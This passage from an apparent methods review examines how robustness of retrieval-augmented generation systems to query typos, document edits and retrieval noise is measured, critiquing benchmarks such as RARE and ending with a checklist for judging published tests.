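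Jang and colleagues also scored the decision to search. They call a system overconfident if it skips a search it needs to answer the question, and underconfident if it searches when it doesn't need to. Misspelled queries produced some of the highest rates of overconfidence, up to 9.4%. A single flip rate for search decisions doesn't distinguish between these errors, which matters because overconfidence leads to wrong answers, while underconfidence mainly wastes money.

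### Scoring against a rule in RARE

Zeng and colleagues don't compare the perturbed answer with the reference run. In *RARE*, they score it against a rule for what a robust system should do:

| | Model knows the answer without documents | Model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Documents lack the answer | Correct answer | "No such info" |

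The function $f$ is 1 if the response follows this rule and 0 otherwise. With $r(q,d)$ as the system's response to query $q$ and documents $d$, and $a$ as the correct answer, each score is an average of $f$:

$$\text{Overall}=\operatorname*{mean}_{q\in Q,\;d\in D}\ f\big(r(q,d),a\big)$$

$$\text{Query}=\operatorname*{mean}_{q'\in Q'}\ f\big(r(q',d_{gt}),a\big)\qquad \text{Document}=\operatorname*{mean}_{d'\in D'}\ f\big(r(q,d'),a\big)$$

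The gold document is $d_{gt}$. The sets $Q'$ and $D'$ contain only the edited versions, while $Q$ and $D$ also include the originals, so the overall score covers cases in which both inputs change at once. A fourth score, retrieval robustness, keeps the original query and uses the top three results from each of three embedding models.

The benchmark has 48,322 questions about company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. GPT-4.1 extracted linked facts from the documents, a language model turned them into questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the results. Zeng and colleagues kept only questions that scored above 3 out of 5 on every criterion. They chose recent, specialised documents so that models would be less likely to know the answers from training. They tested nine generators on 6,000 of the questions at a temperature of 0. The table gives the scores in percent,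 from the highest overall score to the lowest:

| Model | Query | Document | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6 | 49.9 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.1 | 46.9 | 59.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 49.0 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.7 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 44.6 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.3 | 36.3 | 56.7 | 49.8 |
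| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 47.2 | 33.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.1 | 42.2 |

Zeng and colleagues say that systems are weakest against document edits, regardless of the generator. This is true of seven models, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower on retrieval than on document edits. Larger models were not always more robust. Questions that needed several facts were generally harder than those that needed one, and changing single words in the query did more harm than other query changes.

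The low document scores may come partly from a conflict between the prompt and the rule. Under the prompt, the model must answer only from the documents and return "no such info" if they are unrelated to the question. But the rule counts "no such info" as a failure if the model can answer the question unaided. One document edit deletes the answer, so a model that follows the prompt loses points on that edit. A tester who uses this rule should allow the model to answer from memory.

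These scores also measure correctness after an edit, not the change the edit caused. GPT-4.1's query score is 64.5%, but readers can't tell how many of its failures also occurred with the original query. Publishing the score on unedited input next to each result would solve this.

The automatic scoring can also make mistakes. It accepts an answer if one string contains the other, so "12.9%" could pass for "2.9%". Otherwise, it accepts any pair with an embedding similarity above 0.9, which is risky because so many financial answers differ only in a number.

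### Retrieval settings and random seeds

A perturbation's effect can depend on the retrieval settings. Perçin and colleagues tested their query edits with 1, 5 and 10 retrieved passages and found that the effect of each type of edit followed its own trend as the number of passages grew. A result with 5 passages may therefore not hold with 10.

Muthyam varied these settings in 56 runs on 500 SQuAD questions, using a small 2022 generator, FLAN-T5-base. Of these runs, 32 varied the passage size, the number of passages and whether a reranker was on, 12 added noise, and 12 repeated noisy settings with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that someone else can reproduce them. Without noise, the averages were:

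| Passages retrieved | Source passage found | Answer in the prompt | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.426 |

Retrieval improved with every added passage, but the answers got worse with more than three. Muthyam suggests that longer prompts dilute the model's attention or run into the input limit. The limit is the more likely cause, because the software cuts the input at 512 tokens and the question comes after the passages. A prompt slightly over the limit could therefore lose its question. With passages of 140 tokens, exact match was 26.0% for four passages but 45.4% for five, which would be strange if distraction alone were the cause. The tester should check that the longest prompt fits before running a perturbation test.

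Preparing the collection also caused errors. With 80-token passages, the answers to 23 of the 500 questions were lost before any search began, mostly because the program discarded very short leftover pieces. With 140-token passages, the answers to only 3 were lost.

In the noise runs, the program had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of replacing each retrieved passage with a random one. Average F1 fell from 0.548 at 10% noise to 0.485 at 20% and 0.442 at 30%. But the score at 10% noise is higher than every clean average in the table, so something other than noise may have differed between the two sets of runs. The fall from 10% to 30% noise is more reliable than any comparison with the clean runs.

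A new seed changed which passages the program replaced, but not how the model wrote its answer, because the generator always picked the most likely token. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.0091 with two short passages and 0.0108 with five long ones. Muthyam treats the difference as a sign that broader retrieval is less stable, while noting that three seeds are few. That is too few to support even this conclusion, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

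Turning on the reranker also left the reported averages unchanged. It used much the same similarity signal as the retriever, so it was unlikely to reorder the results. The 12 seed runs therefore amount to about six distinct ones.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks a RAG system 200 questions, then misspells one word in each and asks them again:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
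|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 132 | 18 |
| Wrong before the edit | 6 | 44 |

Accuracy falls 6 points, from 75% to 69%. The flip rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. The rate counts only changes between right and wrong, so it leaves out any question that got two different wrong answers.

If typos made no difference, a question that flipped would be equally likely to go either way. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 24 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6:

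$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{24}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{24}\approx 0.02$$

A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 44 tests, which is fairly good evidence that the typos did harm. The size of the drop is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points.

The test works because it compares each question with itself. If the tester treated the two runs as separate groups of 200 questions, the same accuracies would give a *p* of about 0.18. A smaller sample would also raise *p*. With 100 questions and the same proportions (9 flips one way and 3 the other), it would be about 0.15.

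Suppose the tester runs the unchanged questions a second time and 16 of the 200 answers (8%) flip between right and wrong. Then most of the 24 flips (12%) in the typo test could have occurred without any typos, so the tester can't claim that typos changed all 24 answers. This doesn't undermine the McNemar result, because chance flips should go in both directions about equally often.

The tester can also check whether the typos caused more flips than a simple repeat. Suppose 10 questions flipped in both comparisons, 14 only after the typos and 6 only in the repeat. Applying the same test to the 14 and the 6 gives a *p* of about 0.12. The tester has good evidence that accuracy fell, but only weak evidence that answers flipped more often than in the repeat.

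All this assumes that the tester chose the questions without looking at the reference run. If the test includes only questions that the system got right in that run, random variation between runs can only turn right answers into wrong ones, so even a harmless edit will seem to lower accuracy. The tester can avoid this by selecting questions with one set of runs and using a new reference run for the comparison.

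With several runs per condition, the tester should average the results for each question before comparing conditions, because three runs of 200 questions produce 600 answers but only 200 independent observations. Testing many perturbations also produces false alarms. *TempPerturb-Eval* has 440 conditions, 330 of which include a perturbation. If none of those perturbations had any effect, testing each of the 330 conditions at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 16 significant results.

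### A checklist for judging a published test

| Check | What the authors should report | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Which input they edited, at which stage, and whether the edit reached the prompt | "We perturbed the documents", with no further detail |
| Expected result | The right response to each edit, decided before the run | A prompt that asks for refusals and a score that penalises them |
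| Validity check | How many edits someone checked, and how many had changed the meaning by mistake | An embedding threshold as the only check |
| Random baseline | The effect of random edits of the same size, with the same number of attempts | The best of 500 searched edits compared with one random edit |
| Repeated runs | The number of runs and the flip rate between identical inputs | One run per question, or a temperature setting that has no effect |
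| Uncertainty | A paired test or confidence interval, and the number of comparisons made | A ranking of models that differ by a point or less |
| Cost | The number of edits, searches and model calls per question | A success rate with no count of failed attempts |
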